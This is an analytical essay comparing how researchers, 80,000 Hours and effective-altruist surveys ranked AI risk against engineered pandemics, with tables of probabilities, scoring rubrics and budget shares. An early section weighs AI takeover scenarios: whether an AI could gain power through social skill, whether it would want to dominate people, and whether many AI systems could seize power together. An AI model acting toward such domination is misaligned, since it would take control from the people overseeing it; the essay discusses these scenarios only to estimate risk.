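| AI that outperforms people at essentially everything arrives within a century | 50% | 80% |
| It gains the power to dominate humanity | 10% | 5% |
| It has a reason to do so | 10% | 30% |
| It causes extinction or keeps control permanently | 10% | 99% |
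| All four | 0.05% | about 1.2% |

Fodor accepted Ord's 50% for the first step, though he distrusted the surveys behind it. In one that Ord cites, researchers gave an average date of 2061 for an even chance that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but a group asked about occupations instead of tasks said 2138. On the second step, Fodor argued that intelligence alone doesn't bring power. Stalin and Hitler took over existing organisations through political skill and other people's loyalty, and he thought an AI without a body would struggle to inspire that loyalty. He also thought Ord's argument about motives applied mainly to systems that maximise a reward, and that an AI in control might later change its goals.

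Shah agreed with part of the point about motives, but he saw no reason an AI couldn't learn social skills and use them through a screen. He also thought it very unlikely that a system misaligned enough to subjugate people would later change its mind, which accounts for his 99%. The largest disagreement was about the form of the argument. Shah expected there to be many AI systems and thought it unlikely that any single one would become powerful enough to take over. He therefore replaced the second and third steps with a 10% chance that a large share of these systems would want power and manage to take it together. Dividing up the problem this way raised his total by a factor of nearly seven, from about 1% to about 8%, close to Ord's figure.

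Will Bradshaw, who had more background in biosecurity, answered the other half of the critique. He said most people he had spoken to thought it would currently be extremely hard to cause human extinction directly with a pandemic. But he found it odd to be so confident that a suitable pathogen was impossible just because evolution had not produced one, and he expected scientists to get drastically better at searching among possible pathogens over the next hundred years. He considered Fodor's doubts about motive the weakest part of the critique, because the Soviet Union and other states had built weapons meant to spread widely and kill large numbers of civilians. He gave no probabilities, and warned that people in the field often disagree without saying why, for fear of giving away dangerous ideas.

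Fodor's estimate of AI risk is lower than Ord's by a factor of 200, and his estimate of pandemic risk is lower by a factor of more than 10,000, so AI goes from three times the pandemic risk to 250 times. The ratio grows partly because his pandemic calculation includes two separate steps for a failed human response, while his AI calculation includes none, and because his pandemic figure covers only extinction, while his AI figure also counts permanent loss of control.

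AI would still rank above engineered pandemics if Fodor's pandemic estimate were considerably too low. If a suitable pathogen were certain to be possible, that estimate would rise to 0.02%, below his 0.05% for AI. If the chance of being able to make it also rose from 10% to 50%, the estimate would be 0.1%, which is above Fodor's figure for AI but well below either of Shah's. Fodor asked readers not to take his estimates very seriously, and offered them mostly to show how far he disagreed with Ord.

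### Estimates after 2020

Ord revisited his figures in the 2024 talk but did not publish new ones, because the originals were heavily rounded and none of the risks had moved far enough to change them. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and that from nuclear war had risen. He called the changes for pandemics and AI mixed, with no clear direction overall.

On pandemics, Ord was encouraged that developers had several COVID-19 vaccines ready within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least two years. He also had hopes for technologies that work against almost any pathogen, such as sequencing all the genetic material in waste water, or cleaning indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light. But governments had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, gain-of-function research had carried on much as before, and language models were making dangerous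 knowledge easier to acquire.

The leading AI systems had changed from game-playing agents to language models. These were not inherently agents, so the scenario in Ord's book no longer applied directly, and they had learned a great deal about human values from their training text. But the largest technology companies were now racing one another, which worried Ord a lot, while governments had begun to take the risk seriously. So Ord, whose estimates are the best known, did not think that the ranking of AI and engineered pandemics had reversed from 2019 to 2024, or that the gap between them had clearly widened.

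The Forecasting Research Institute collected many more opinions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 80 experts on various risks. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar set out the results for AI and Bridget Williams those for biology, each writing with the institute. These are the median estimates:

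| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Pathogens, engineered and natural | 0.012% | 1.01% |

Engineered pathogens account for 0.01 percentage points of the superforecasters' 0.012%, so the superforecasters considered AI 38 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Among the experts the factor is about three, the same as in Ord's table, but it compares AI specialists' answers about AI with biology specialists' answers about pathogens, and only seven biology specialists answered the final survey. Each group's own ranking of the risks is a better check. Williams reports that every group considered biological risks less likely to cause extinction than either AI or nuclear weapons.

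The organisers also kept the questions about catastrophic pathogens out of the main tournament, because discussing them might have produced dangerous ideas. Participants answered those questions in surveys, without writing out their reasons, whereas on AI they debated in teams, revised their forecasts and had incentives to be accurate. This difference could explain some of the superforecasters' 38-fold gap. The experts were not a representative sample, since the institute recruited some of them through organisations that work on existential risk. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, against 1% for the median superforecaster.

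The tournament also asked about disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing one by 2100, and engineered pathogens 0.8%. In 2008 the conference participants had put engineered pandemics ahead of AI for disasters of roughly this size (at least a billion deaths). This is the closest the risk estimates come to a reversal, but the two groups were different people answering differently worded questions, so it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

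Participants were also asked how they would divide money and researchers among the risks. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share in nearly every case, including when allocating an extra $10,000 and about 100 new researchers. The exception was the superforecasters' final answer on how to spend $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything, which gave the most to nuclear weapons. They had also judged nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, so they probably favored AI for extra money partly because it was already getting so little.

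Hadshar's comparison with earlier estimates gives Fodor's figure for AI as 0.0005%, but the correct figure is 0.05%. The error makes his estimate of AI risk look two and a half times as high as his estimate of pandemic risk, when it is actually 250 times as high.

Among more recent estimates, Ajeya Cotra's from 2025 show a much wider gap between AI and engineered pandemics than Ord's, a factor of about seven to thirty, though her treatment of overlapping cases may explain part of it. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI capable of taking over the world if it wanted to, whereas in 2020 he had put the chance of AI surpassing humanity this century at 50%. On his old method, this raises the first of the two probabilities behind one in ten. If the first rose to 80% and the second stayed at 20%, the risk from AI would be 16%, though his view of the second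 may also have changed.

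## How 80,000 Hours ranked the two problems

Problem rankings depend on more than estimates of danger. 80,000 Hours has published such rankings for over a decade and has put AI first since 2016. It is harder to establish where it ranked biosecurity in those early years.

### How the scores work

80,000 Hours used to give each problem a numerical score. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains the method, which began at Open Philanthropy and which 80,000 Hours developed with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute. The aim is to estimate how much good one more person or dollar would do. That is hard to judge in one go, so the method splits it into three factors:

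- Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem.
- Solvability is the fraction of the problem that people would solve by doubling their effort.
- Neglectedness is how little effort the problem gets now. One newcomer enlarges a field of 100 people by 1%, but a field of 10,000 by only 0.01%.

The three multiply together:

good done per extra person = good done by solving the problem × fraction solved by doubling the effort × share that one person adds to the effort

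Each factor varies enormously from problem to problem, so 80,000 Hours scored them on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much and one means about three times. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the three scores can be added together.

| Points | Scale: extinction risk removed by solving the problem | Neglectedness: direct spending per year | Solvability: share solved by doubling the effort |
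|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | | |
| 14 | 1% | | |
| 12 | 0.1% | $100,000 or less | |
| 10 | 0.01% | $1 million | |
| 8 | 0.001% | $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | 0.000001% | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | $100 billion | 0.01% |

80,000 Hours measures scale in several ways, and it gives a 1% cut in extinction risk the same 14 points as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. That equivalence reflects the weight it gives to future generations, so someone who cares only about people alive today would probably score both AI and pandemics lower.

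The scores for neglectedness and solvability only make sense together. A commenter on *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, a forum post from February 2017, gave the example of a drug that costs $1 billion to develop. If funding stands at $10 million, doubling it adds only 1% of the cost, and the problem looks nearly hopeless. At $100 million, doubling adds 10%. Solvability rises from 4 to 6, but neglectedness falls from 8 to 6, so the total stays the same. This is right because a dollar buys the same progress in both cases.

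Robert Wiblin's profile of AI risk for 80,000 Hours, from about 2017, shows what the method gave for AI:

| Factor | Wiblin's estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1–10% chance of a serious catastrophe within 100 years | 15 out of 16 |
| Neglectedness | $10 million of funding a year | 8 out of 12 |
| Solvability | Doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1% | 4 out of 8 |
| Total | | 27 out of 36 |

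A scale score of 15 is halfway between the rows for 1% and 10%, which on a logarithmic scale means a risk of about 3%. Doubling the effort would remove a hundredth of that, or 0.03 percentage points. Wiblin thought fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on AI safety. If doubling the effort means adding 100 more, each of them lowers the risk by about 0.0003 percentage points, or 1 in 300,000. The conversion table that 80,000 Hours published alongside its rubric gives the same figure. However, the organisation calls such figures extremely approximate and prefers to use the scores only for comparing problems.

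AI's scale score may be slightly too high. The rubric measures extinction risk, while Wiblin estimated the chance of a "serious catastrophe", which could include disasters that humanity would survive. If only a third of those catastrophes would cause extinction, AI's score would drop by one point.

80,000 Hours gave little weight to differences of that size. It was reasonably confident that one problem was better to work on than another only if their scores were at least four points apart, which is a factor of 100. It treated a gap of three points or fewer as more of a close call, even though a three-point gap nominally meant that one problem was 30 times as good to work on.

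### The lists up to 2016

An early list, 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?*, has a single entry for all global catastrophic risks. On a five-point scale unrelated to the later rubric, it scores them 4 for importance, 2 for tractability and 5 for uncrowdedness. Research into which problems to prioritise and the promotion of effective altruism both ranked higher, with scores of 5, 4 and 5. Catastrophic risks scored low on tractability because nobody knew which measures would work, and 80,000 Hours worried that research into the dangers of synthetic biology might accidentally help someone discover a dangerous use for it.

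In one sentence, the entry names artificial general intelligence and synthetic biology as technologies that might produce some of the most significant risks this century. 80,000 Hours called this an unusual view that it took seriously. It didn't say which technology was worse, so this list supports neither side.

80,000 Hours published separate profiles of the two problems in April 2016. *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) announced the AI profile and described the work as mostly neglected, with total funding well under $10 million a year. *Why and how to use your career to work on biosecurity* (2016) announced the biosecurity profile and warned that natural pandemics and engineered pathogens could kill millions or even billions of people. It also described promising ways to reduce the risk, such as regulating dangerous research and detecting outbreaks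 earlier.

According to Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference work, 80,000 Hours scored its ten most promising areas in 2016 and gave AI the highest score. It rated AI over a thousand times as promising as health in the developing world, the lowest of the ten, so their scores differed by more than six points. 80,000 Hours "recommended" only three areas: AI, promoting effective altruism, and prioritisation research. It labelled the other seven "sometimes recommended". AI was therefore the only specific danger in the top tier, which did not include biosecurity.

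This seems to conflict with the introduction to the organisation's 2026 list, which states that 80,000 Hours has ranked both advanced AI and catastrophic pandemics "as top issues since 2016". That is true only if a "top issue" is anything on the list of ten and biosecurity was on that list. It probably was, since the profile had come out in April. But AI and pandemics were not ranked equally in 2016. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) is more exact, and says that AI alone has been its "top pressing problem" since 2016.

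It is unknown how far biosecurity ranked behind AI. A search for an archived copy of the 2016 profile found neither the profile nor its score. If biosecurity was one of the ten, it fell somewhere between AI and developing-world health, so the gap between it and AI could have been anything from slight to a factor of a thousand.

The 2016 biosecurity score, if found, would be comparable with an AI score from 2016, but possibly not with Wiblin's 2017 AI score of 27, because 80,000 Hours had rewritten its rubric by February 2017. Solvability changed from a qualitative rating to the percentage of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. Neglectedness now covered only money and people deliberately directed at the problem.

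### Sandberg's dissent

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the report on the 2008 survey, ranked the problems differently from 80,000 Hours. In *Best problems to work on?*, a post on his blog, he plotted the 80,000 Hours scores in three dimensions, one for each factor, and then gave his own rough ranking. Among existential risks, he put nuclear war first, biotechnology second and AI third.

The post probably dates from 2017 or soon after. Sandberg was responding to an overview that 80,000 Hours had published by 2016, and he says his concern about nuclear war is "not because of the current incumbent of the White House". That disclaimer makes most sense after Donald Trump took office in January 2017.

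Sandberg put nuclear war first because he thought it was the largest existing risk. On biotechnology, he reasoned that a technology is easiest to steer while it is young, but may be too entrenched to change by the time its harms are visible. He thought there was still time to invent protections against dangerous biology before that happened, and that the field was somewhat neglected.

Sandberg ranked AI third "for humanity", but thought it might come first for research groups like the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, because they could do something about its neglect while they worked out how much priority it deserved. He could therefore work alongside people working on AI and still tell a government to worry about biology first.

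His post is good evidence that a longtermist, even one who had worked for years alongside Bostrom and Ord, could rank biology above AI before 2020. But he was asking which problem is most urgent at present, which favours dangers that already exist over those that may arrive in a few decades. His ranking is compatible with the 2008 survey, which ranked AI higher for extinction risk, and nothing in the post suggests that he thought pandemics were more likely than AI to end humanity over the whole century.

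### Lewis's comparison of March 2020

In 2020 80,000 Hours replaced its biosecurity profile with a much longer one on global catastrophic biological risks by Gregory Lewis, who worked on them at the Future of Humanity Institute. 80,000 Hours dates the profile to 1 March, but the text mentions the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March, so someone revised it after publication. Lewis thought COVID-19 very unlikely to threaten extinction, and his comparison with AI doesn't depend on the outbreak. A profile this long takes months to write, so the comparison probably reflects his view before the outbreak, though this is less certain than for Ord's book.

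Lewis counts a biological disaster as a global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) if it kills roughly a tenth of humanity or more. He put the chance of one caused by people, deliberately or by accident, at around 1% or more this century, and the chance of a natural one lower. Ord's one-in-thirty estimate was for an existential catastrophe, which is much worse, so Lewis was probably less alarmed than Ord.

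Lewis thought that AI likely posed the greater risk overall. In an ideal longtermist portfolio, he wrote, biology should be "a more junior member" than AI, though "not massively more junior". His view deserves some weight because he had chosen to work on biology and was writing to recruit others, so any professional bias would have pushed him towards ranking biology higher.

The ranking depends partly on whether civilisation would recover. Lewis believed that most GCBRs would leave survivors. Even a disaster that killed 99% of people would leave about 78 million, more than the estimated human population at any time in prehistory, and they would have far more knowledge and technology. Someone confident that they would rebuild should care mainly about extinction, which makes biology less important relative to AI. That gap narrows if a disaster with survivors could still do lasting damage. The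 survivors might face a second catastrophe while still weak, for example, or build a worse civilisation than the one they lost.

By total spending, biosecurity was much less neglected than AI safety. The United States planned to spend around $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, while the whole world spent tens of millions of dollars a year on AI safety. Lewis discounted the global biosecurity budget to about $1 billion because some of that money does little against the worst disasters. On the old rubric, $1 billion scores 4 for neglectedness and, say, $30 million scores 7, so AI would be three points ahead on neglectedness.

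But Lewis also saw "relatively greater neglect" of biology among people concerned mainly with the long-term future. Billions of dollars were flowing into the field, but very few of those directing the money put extreme catastrophes first, so a newcomer who did could have a good deal of influence. Lewis thought an effective altruist who became a vaccine researcher would achieve little that another competent researcher wouldn't, but one who helped to set science budgets could redirect work that other people were already paying for. He also found gaps that would take little money to fill. The treaty that bans biological weapons had about three full-time staff and a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's restaurant, and its 2018 meeting ended a day early for lack of money.

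80,000 Hours has used very different figures for biosecurity funding. In 2024 it put global climate funding at $1.265 trillion a year, about ten times the funding for biosecurity, which implies about $126 billion for biosecurity. That amount scores 0 on the rubric, while Lewis's $1 billion scores 4. 80,000 Hours started to feel confident that one problem beats another at a gap of four points, and here the entire gap comes from what is counted as biosecurity.

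Lewis recommended that people with skills especially suited to biology explore it before considering a move to AI, and that those with no strong leaning treat biology as a reasonable candidate alongside AI. The rubric adds 4 points for someone who could become a world leader in a field, 2 for a reasonable fit and 0 for a bad one. A virologist who could become a world leader in biology but would be only a reasonable fit for AI research therefore gains two points by staying in biology, which represents a factor of ten. If AI's lead was as small as "not massively more junior" implies, this difference in fit could easily outweigh it.

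### How a shared label hides an order

Lewis's profile is labelled "Recommended", with the explanation that GCBRs are "among the most pressing problems to work on". Wiblin's profile had used the same explanation for AI, under the label "Recommended – first tier". By March 2020, then, biosecurity had the kind of label it lacked in 2016. If these labels meant the same thing throughout, biosecurity was catching up with AI in the years before 2020. If AI only overtook biosecurity later, biosecurity should have been level or ahead in those years.

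The 2016 and 2017 labels may not have meant the same thing. "First tier" suggests that by 2017 there was a second tier of recommended problems, which didn't exist in the 2016 scheme. The scope also changed, since the 2016 profile covered biosecurity in general, while Lewis wrote only about the worst disasters. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow, carefully chosen problems tend to score better than broad ones, much as fighting malaria looks better than improving global health. The narrower scope alone could therefore have led to a better label for biology.

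Lewis's profile also rates GCBRs in words instead of points. Work on them could have a "very large" positive impact, the issue is "somewhat neglected", and progress is "moderately tractable". OmariZi, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted the AI ratings from that period, which are identical on all three factors. These summary ratings don't rank either problem above the other, but Lewis says in the same profile that AI should have the larger place.

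OmariZi was puzzled that factory farming ranked well below AI despite having nearly the same ratings. Ben, at 80,000 Hours, replied that the rating words cover wide ranges. 80,000 Hours estimated the risk of a severe, perhaps existential, catastrophe from AI at about 10%, and thought that ending factory farming would raise the expected value of the future by 0.01% to 0.1%. The summaries called one impact "very large" and the other "large", but they differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Similarly, "somewhat neglected" covered both about $100 million a year for AI and about $1 billion for biology.

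Ben added that the ranking was partly an overall judgement call, so readers can't reconstruct it from the published ratings. *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a forum post that questions this practice, quotes the organisation as saying that it regularly surveys subject experts and "generalist advisors who share our values", and assigns one person to gather opinions and settle the official position on the list. The ranking is therefore a fair guide to what well-connected longtermists thought, but not an independent check on their views.

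Ben's figures also allow a rough update of AI's score. On the old rubric, a 10% risk scores 16 points and annual funding of $100 million scores 6. He still expected that doubling the effort would remove about 1% of the risk, which scores 4. The total is 26, one point lower than in about 2017. 80,000 Hours had become more worried about AI, but funding had grown tenfold, which made each additional dollar slightly less valuable. Greater concern about AI therefore doesn't have to widen its lead in a problem ranking.

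### The ranking from 2022 to 2026

80,000 Hours became blunter about AI after 2020. In its 2022 profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, it put the risk at around 10% and judged that no other known problem threatened humanity's long-run prospects as much. Its *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, the shorter profile that now introduces the subject, cites researchers who put the chance of a biological catastrophe causing extinction in the next 100 years above 1 in 10,000 and possibly as high as 1 in 100. On the old rubric, a 1 in 10,000 risk scores 10 for scale and a 1 in 100 risk scores 14, while AI's 10% scores 16. AI therefore leads by two to six points before neglectedness and solvability are counted, although its 10% also covers catastrophes short of extinction.

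In October 2024, 80,000 Hours sorted its list into the most pressing problems, "emerging challenges" about which it was still very uncertain, and other pressing problems. *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) moved factory farming into the top category and climate change out of it. Within the top category, it ranked factory farming roughly on a par with smaller existential risks such as nuclear weapons, but below risks with "single or even double-digit chances" of causing an existential catastrophe this century, giving AI as the example. In 80,000 Hours' own profile of pandemics, the estimated risk reaches single-digit percentages only at the very top of the range.

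The larger change came the next year, and it affected where 80,000 Hours put its effort more than how it ranked the problems. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, because it thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030. The list page dates the decision to April 2025, but Niel Bowerman and 80,000 Hours (2025) had already posted it on the forum on 20 March as *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*.

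Under the new approach, 80,000 Hours does little or no research into careers unrelated to AI. It still covers biosecurity where AI makes the danger worse, and its job board still lists other biosecurity jobs, though these have to meet a higher bar. It acknowledged that the areas it was leaving would become more neglected, and suggested that someone else might start a careers service for biosecurity. By its own method, greater neglect makes an extra person in biosecurity more valuable. 80,000 Hours also pointed out that AI was staying at the top of its ranking, where it had been for nine years.

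In June 2025 80,000 Hours replaced the three categories with something closer to a single ranking, which makes the order easier to read. It dropped effective altruism and global priorities research from the list, so that two of the three areas it had recommended in 2016 disappeared and only AI remained. By June 2026 the menu on its website named seven core problems in this order:

1. Power-seeking AI systems
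2. Extreme power concentration
3. Engineered pandemics
4. Great power conflict
5. Factory farming
6. Global health
7. Climate change

80,000 Hours ranks engineered pandemics above every problem on its main list that isn't chiefly about AI, though it is "pretty sure" that the exact order is wrong in some ways. Part of its case for ranking them so high is now that AI may make biological weapons easier to build. It also thinks AI and biological risks would plausibly still rank highest for someone who cared only about people alive today, provided that person expected AGI as soon as 2030.

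One problem on this list overtook pandemics. In October 2024, 80,000 Hours listed "stable totalitarianism" among its emerging challenges, not its most pressing problems. In June 2025 it replaced that entry with one on people using AI to seize power, and put it near the top. A year later the problem, now called extreme power concentration, ranked above engineered pandemics. But this danger comes from people whose AI systems obey them. Unaligned AI, which longtermists had been comparing with pandemics since Bostrom's 2002 paper, already ranked first in 2016.

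## What leaders and members said the shares should be

The 80,000 Hours ranking reflects the judgement of one organisation and its advisers. Surveys include more people, and in some of them respondents give their preferred shares. One of the two main series polls senior people from effective-altruist organisations whom the Centre for Effective Altruism invites to a private meeting, known until 2019 as the EA Leaders Forum. The other, the EA Survey, is open to anyone and draws roughly two to three thousand replies.

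AI ranked ahead of biosecurity in both series, before and after the pandemic. Its lead was very small when people rated causes one at a time, but when they divided up a budget, they gave AI three or four times as much as biosecurity.

### Leaders in 2017 and 2018

80,000 Hours polled 38 people in August 2017 for *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) and 37 people in June 2018 for *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). In both years, leaders answered the main question about causes by comparing the value of a donation to four funds, which covered global development, animal welfare, the effective altruism community and the long-term future. AI and pandemics both belong under the long-term future, so a leader who cared only about AI would have given the same answer as one who cared only about pandemics.

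The Long-Term Future Fund received 11.75 of 23 votes for the most cost-effective fund in 2017, with ties splitting a vote, and 18 of 28 in 2018. These votes show that longtermism was popular with leaders, but not how leaders ranked the problems within it. Leaders were also judging the value of one more donation, which is closer to ranking problems than to stating a preferred share.

Other questions in the same surveys do separate the two fields. Leaders named the kinds of expertise they wanted more of, both at their own organisation and in the movement as a whole. These are the numbers who named each one:

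| Expertise | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning, for the whole movement | 14 | 19 |
| Biology and life sciences, for the whole movement | 9 | 3 |
| AI and machine learning, for own organisation | 9 | 11 |
| Biology and life sciences, for own organisation | 2 | 4 |

AI expertise was ahead in both surveys, and its lead for the movement as a whole grew sharply between them. But a skill can be scarce even if the problem it addresses is unimportant, and a high-priority field may already have enough experts. In both years, the skill leaders most often wanted for the whole movement was government and policy expertise, which is useful for either problem.

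In 2018, 80,000 Hours also asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to bring into the community one person who could get a particular job. Eighteen leaders answered. The jobs included policy research at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security to prevent the worst biological disasters, and technical research at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit.

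| Job | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research (technical) | $350,000 | $2,500,000 | $8,200,000 |
| AI strategy research | $190,000 | $1,430,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Biological risk policy research | $250,000 | $950,000 | $3,800,000 |

The leaders' median valuation of a technical AI researcher was about 2.6 times that of a researcher on biological risk. AI strategy is probably the fairer comparison, since it is also mostly desk research on what governments and organisations should do. The factor there is only 1.5. The leaders differed from one another by far more than this. For AI strategy, the 90th percentile of their valuations was more than 50 times the 10th, and the 10th percentile was lower than the 10th percentile for biological risk.

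80,000 Hours warned that these answers depend on what each leader thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. They also depend on how rare good candidates are. Still, the answers date from well before COVID-19 and lean the same way as those about skills.

### The shares leaders chose in 2019 and 2020

Leaders first divided a budget between AI and biosecurity in 2019. Around 1 July, the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours sent a survey to 56 people invited to that year's forum, and 33 replied. The organizations asked roughly what percentage of resources the effective altruism community should "devote to the following areas over the next five years". They defined those resources as some fraction of Open Philanthropy's funding, possible donations from other large donors, and the skills and influence of the thousand or so most engaged people.

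The list had two rows for AI, one for work that assumes advanced AI will arrive soon (shorter timelines) and one for work that assumes it will take longer. These are the average answers, some of them rounded:

| Area | Mean share |
|---|---|
| AI, shorter timelines | about 18% |
| AI, longer timelines | about 10–12% |
| AI, both rows together | about 30% |
| Biosecurity | about 9% |
| Global health and animal welfare, three rows together | 23.5% |
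| Community building and research on priorities, two rows together | 20.3% |

Leaders wanted to spend more on AI than on biosecurity. AI's row for shorter timelines alone gets twice as much as biosecurity, and its two rows together get more than three times as much. Its row for longer timelines is nearly level with biosecurity, so comparing only those two badly understates how much leaders wanted to spend on AI.

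Adding the two AI rows together matters more for AI's rank among all the causes. Each row is below the 20.3% for community building and priorities research and the 23.5% for global health and animal welfare, but their sum is higher than either figure. The organisers noted that no single row averaged 20%. They had asked how likely it was that some neglected problem deserved more than 20% of resources, and they concluded that this bar was too high because such a problem would outrank everything on the list. That was true of the rows as listed, but the two AI rows together exceed 20%.

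In the summer of 2019, months before the pandemic, some respondents close to the movement's leadership thought AI's share was too large. Asked which mistakes the community might regret in five years, one named overfunding AI, and another feared that a large bet on AI would fail. A third complained that longtermists had too little to do outside AI and biology.

The 2020 meeting, now called the EA Coordination Forum, had a narrower focus and more staff from longtermist organisations. In a published summary of its survey, AI received 28% and biosecurity 9%. Community building, priorities research and work on better reasoning together received 23%, global poverty 9% and animal welfare 8%. The summary combined AI into one category, which makes its lead easy to see.

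Biosecurity's share was therefore about the same in a pandemic year as in the year before. The guest lists differed, so some individuals may have raised their biosecurity figure while new guests lowered the average. But leaders as a group didn't respond to COVID-19 by asking for a much larger share for biosecurity, and AI already had a threefold lead by 2020.

### How representative the leaders were

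Critics objected every year that these surveys covered a narrow group. In the discussion under *Survey of leaders in the EA community*, one commenter sorted the organisations in the 2017 sample by cause and argued that nobody should treat it as a general survey of leaders' priorities. In 2019 another critic calculated that about half the respondents worked in London and 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area. Most of their organisations worked on existential risk or the long-term future, and global poverty groups were largely missing.

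The Centre for Effective Altruism's director accepted much of this. Staff had drawn up a long list, asked some outside advisers for names and then voted on each person, so their own networks had probably shaped who was invited. The director thought the name "leaders forum" was probably a mistake and suggested thinking of the guests as people staff had found it useful to bring together.

In the 2018 survey, the size of the gaps between funds depended heavily on who was asked. The median leader considered a donation to the Long-Term Future Fund about 17 times as cost-effective as one to the Animal Welfare Fund and about 33 times as cost-effective as one to the global development fund. When 80,000 Hours added the answers of eleven people who worked on animal welfare or global poverty, those ratios fell to about four and ten, though the funds' order stayed the same.

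Defenders of the forum replied that its guests held much the same priorities as the movement's most committed members. They drew on *EA Survey 2019*, the members' survey run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It asked people how engaged they were with effective altruism. About 450 of 2,100 respondents placed themselves at the top of a five-point scale, which suggests roughly a thousand such people in the whole movement.

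| Area | Forum guests: mean preferred share | Most engaged members: choice of top cause |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term future | 54% | 48% |
| Community building and priorities research | 20% | 28% |
| Near-term causes | 24% | 24% |

The figures match closely, although the columns measure different things. A person who names AI as the top cause might want to give it 30% of the budget or 90%. Including people one step down the engagement scale lowers the longtermist figure to 43%, which is still close to the forum's. Global poverty and climate change were the most popular causes among people in the middle of the scale, so the main divide was between committed members and newer or less involved ones.

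Denise, a forum user, countered that people who disliked the emphasis on the long-term future may have become less engaged, or left, without changing their donations or careers. The remaining core would then agree with the leaders partly because those who disagreed had gone. Rethink Priorities found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining, and that most of those had moved towards the long-term future, so persuasion explains some of the agreement. But the survey reached people who had stayed, so it can't show how many left.

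This argument applies mostly to comparisons between longtermist causes and everything else. A guest list full of longtermists distorts the comparison between AI and biosecurity less, because it inflates both shares. To use invented numbers, suppose longtermists would give AI 40% and biosecurity 12%, while everyone else would give them 6% and 2%. AI's share would be about three times biosecurity's in both groups.

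| Make-up of the sample | AI | Biosecurity | Everything else | AI as a multiple of biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% longtermists | 33% | 10% | 57% | 3.3 |
| 40% longtermists | 20% | 6% | 74% | 3.3 |

Halving the proportion of longtermists takes a large amount away from both problems and barely affects the ratio between them.

People outside the longtermist core seem to like biosecurity relatively more, so including more of them would change the ratio. When Rethink Priorities made members pick one broad area, 85% of those who had rated AI a top priority chose the long-term future, compared with 55% of those who had rated biosecurity a top priority. In the 2022 edition, reported in *EA Survey*, people who gave great weight to the very long-term future, or who were comfortable backing long shots, also tended to favour AI, but these beliefs had much less to do with their support for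 biosecurity. Inviting mainly committed longtermists therefore probably exaggerates AI's lead.

Which longtermists attended also matters. The 2018 sample included one person each from AI Impacts, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, DeepMind, MIRI and OpenAI, all of which work on AI. No organisation on the published list worked mainly on biosecurity. The organisations named in 2019 included DeepMind and MIRI but again none devoted to biosecurity, though several respondents came from institutes that studied both AI and biosecurity.

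Selection could easily have made AI's lead over biosecurity look larger than it was among longtermists generally, but it is hard to see how it could have created the whole lead. In 2019 AI led by about 21 percentage points on average, or 693 points across 33 respondents. One respondent could add at most 100 points to that total, by giving everything to AI, so erasing the lead would require removing at least seven people. The true number would be higher, because almost every respondent also gave something to near-term causes and community building.

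### Members' ratings before and after COVID-19

The EA Survey reaches people who would never be invited to the forum. Respondents mostly give ratings, so the results show how they rank causes better than what share they think each cause should get.

AI was ahead of biosecurity here too before the pandemic. In 2018 it received the second-largest number of top-priority ratings, after global poverty, while only about 4% of people gave biosecurity that rating. In 2019 climate change pushed AI into third place by a small margin, and biosecurity stayed at 4%. On average ratings, which use everyone's whole set of answers, Rethink Priorities listed the top five causes for 2019 in this order:

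1. Global poverty
2. Research into which causes to prioritise
3. AI risk
4. Climate change
5. Biosecurity

At least 44% of respondents called each of these five a top or near-top priority. So biosecurity was a mainstream concern among members before COVID-19, though very few put it first.

The proportion rating biosecurity the top cause rose from 4% to 6% in 2020, after the pandemic began, and its average rating climbed steeply between 2020 and 2022. *EA Survey* suggests COVID-19 as one possible reason. But nuclear security's rating also climbed steeply over those two years, perhaps because of the war in Ukraine, and AI's had been rising steadily since 2019. Some of the increase in biosecurity's rating may reflect the movement paying more attention to existential risk in general.

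By late 2022 biosecurity had almost caught up with AI in members' ratings. If each respondent is scored 1 for rating AI higher, 0 for rating biosecurity higher and 0.5 for a tie, the average was close to 0.5, which means that nearly as many respondents favoured biosecurity as favoured AI. AI still had many more top-priority ratings, and it was the highest-rated cause among highly engaged members.

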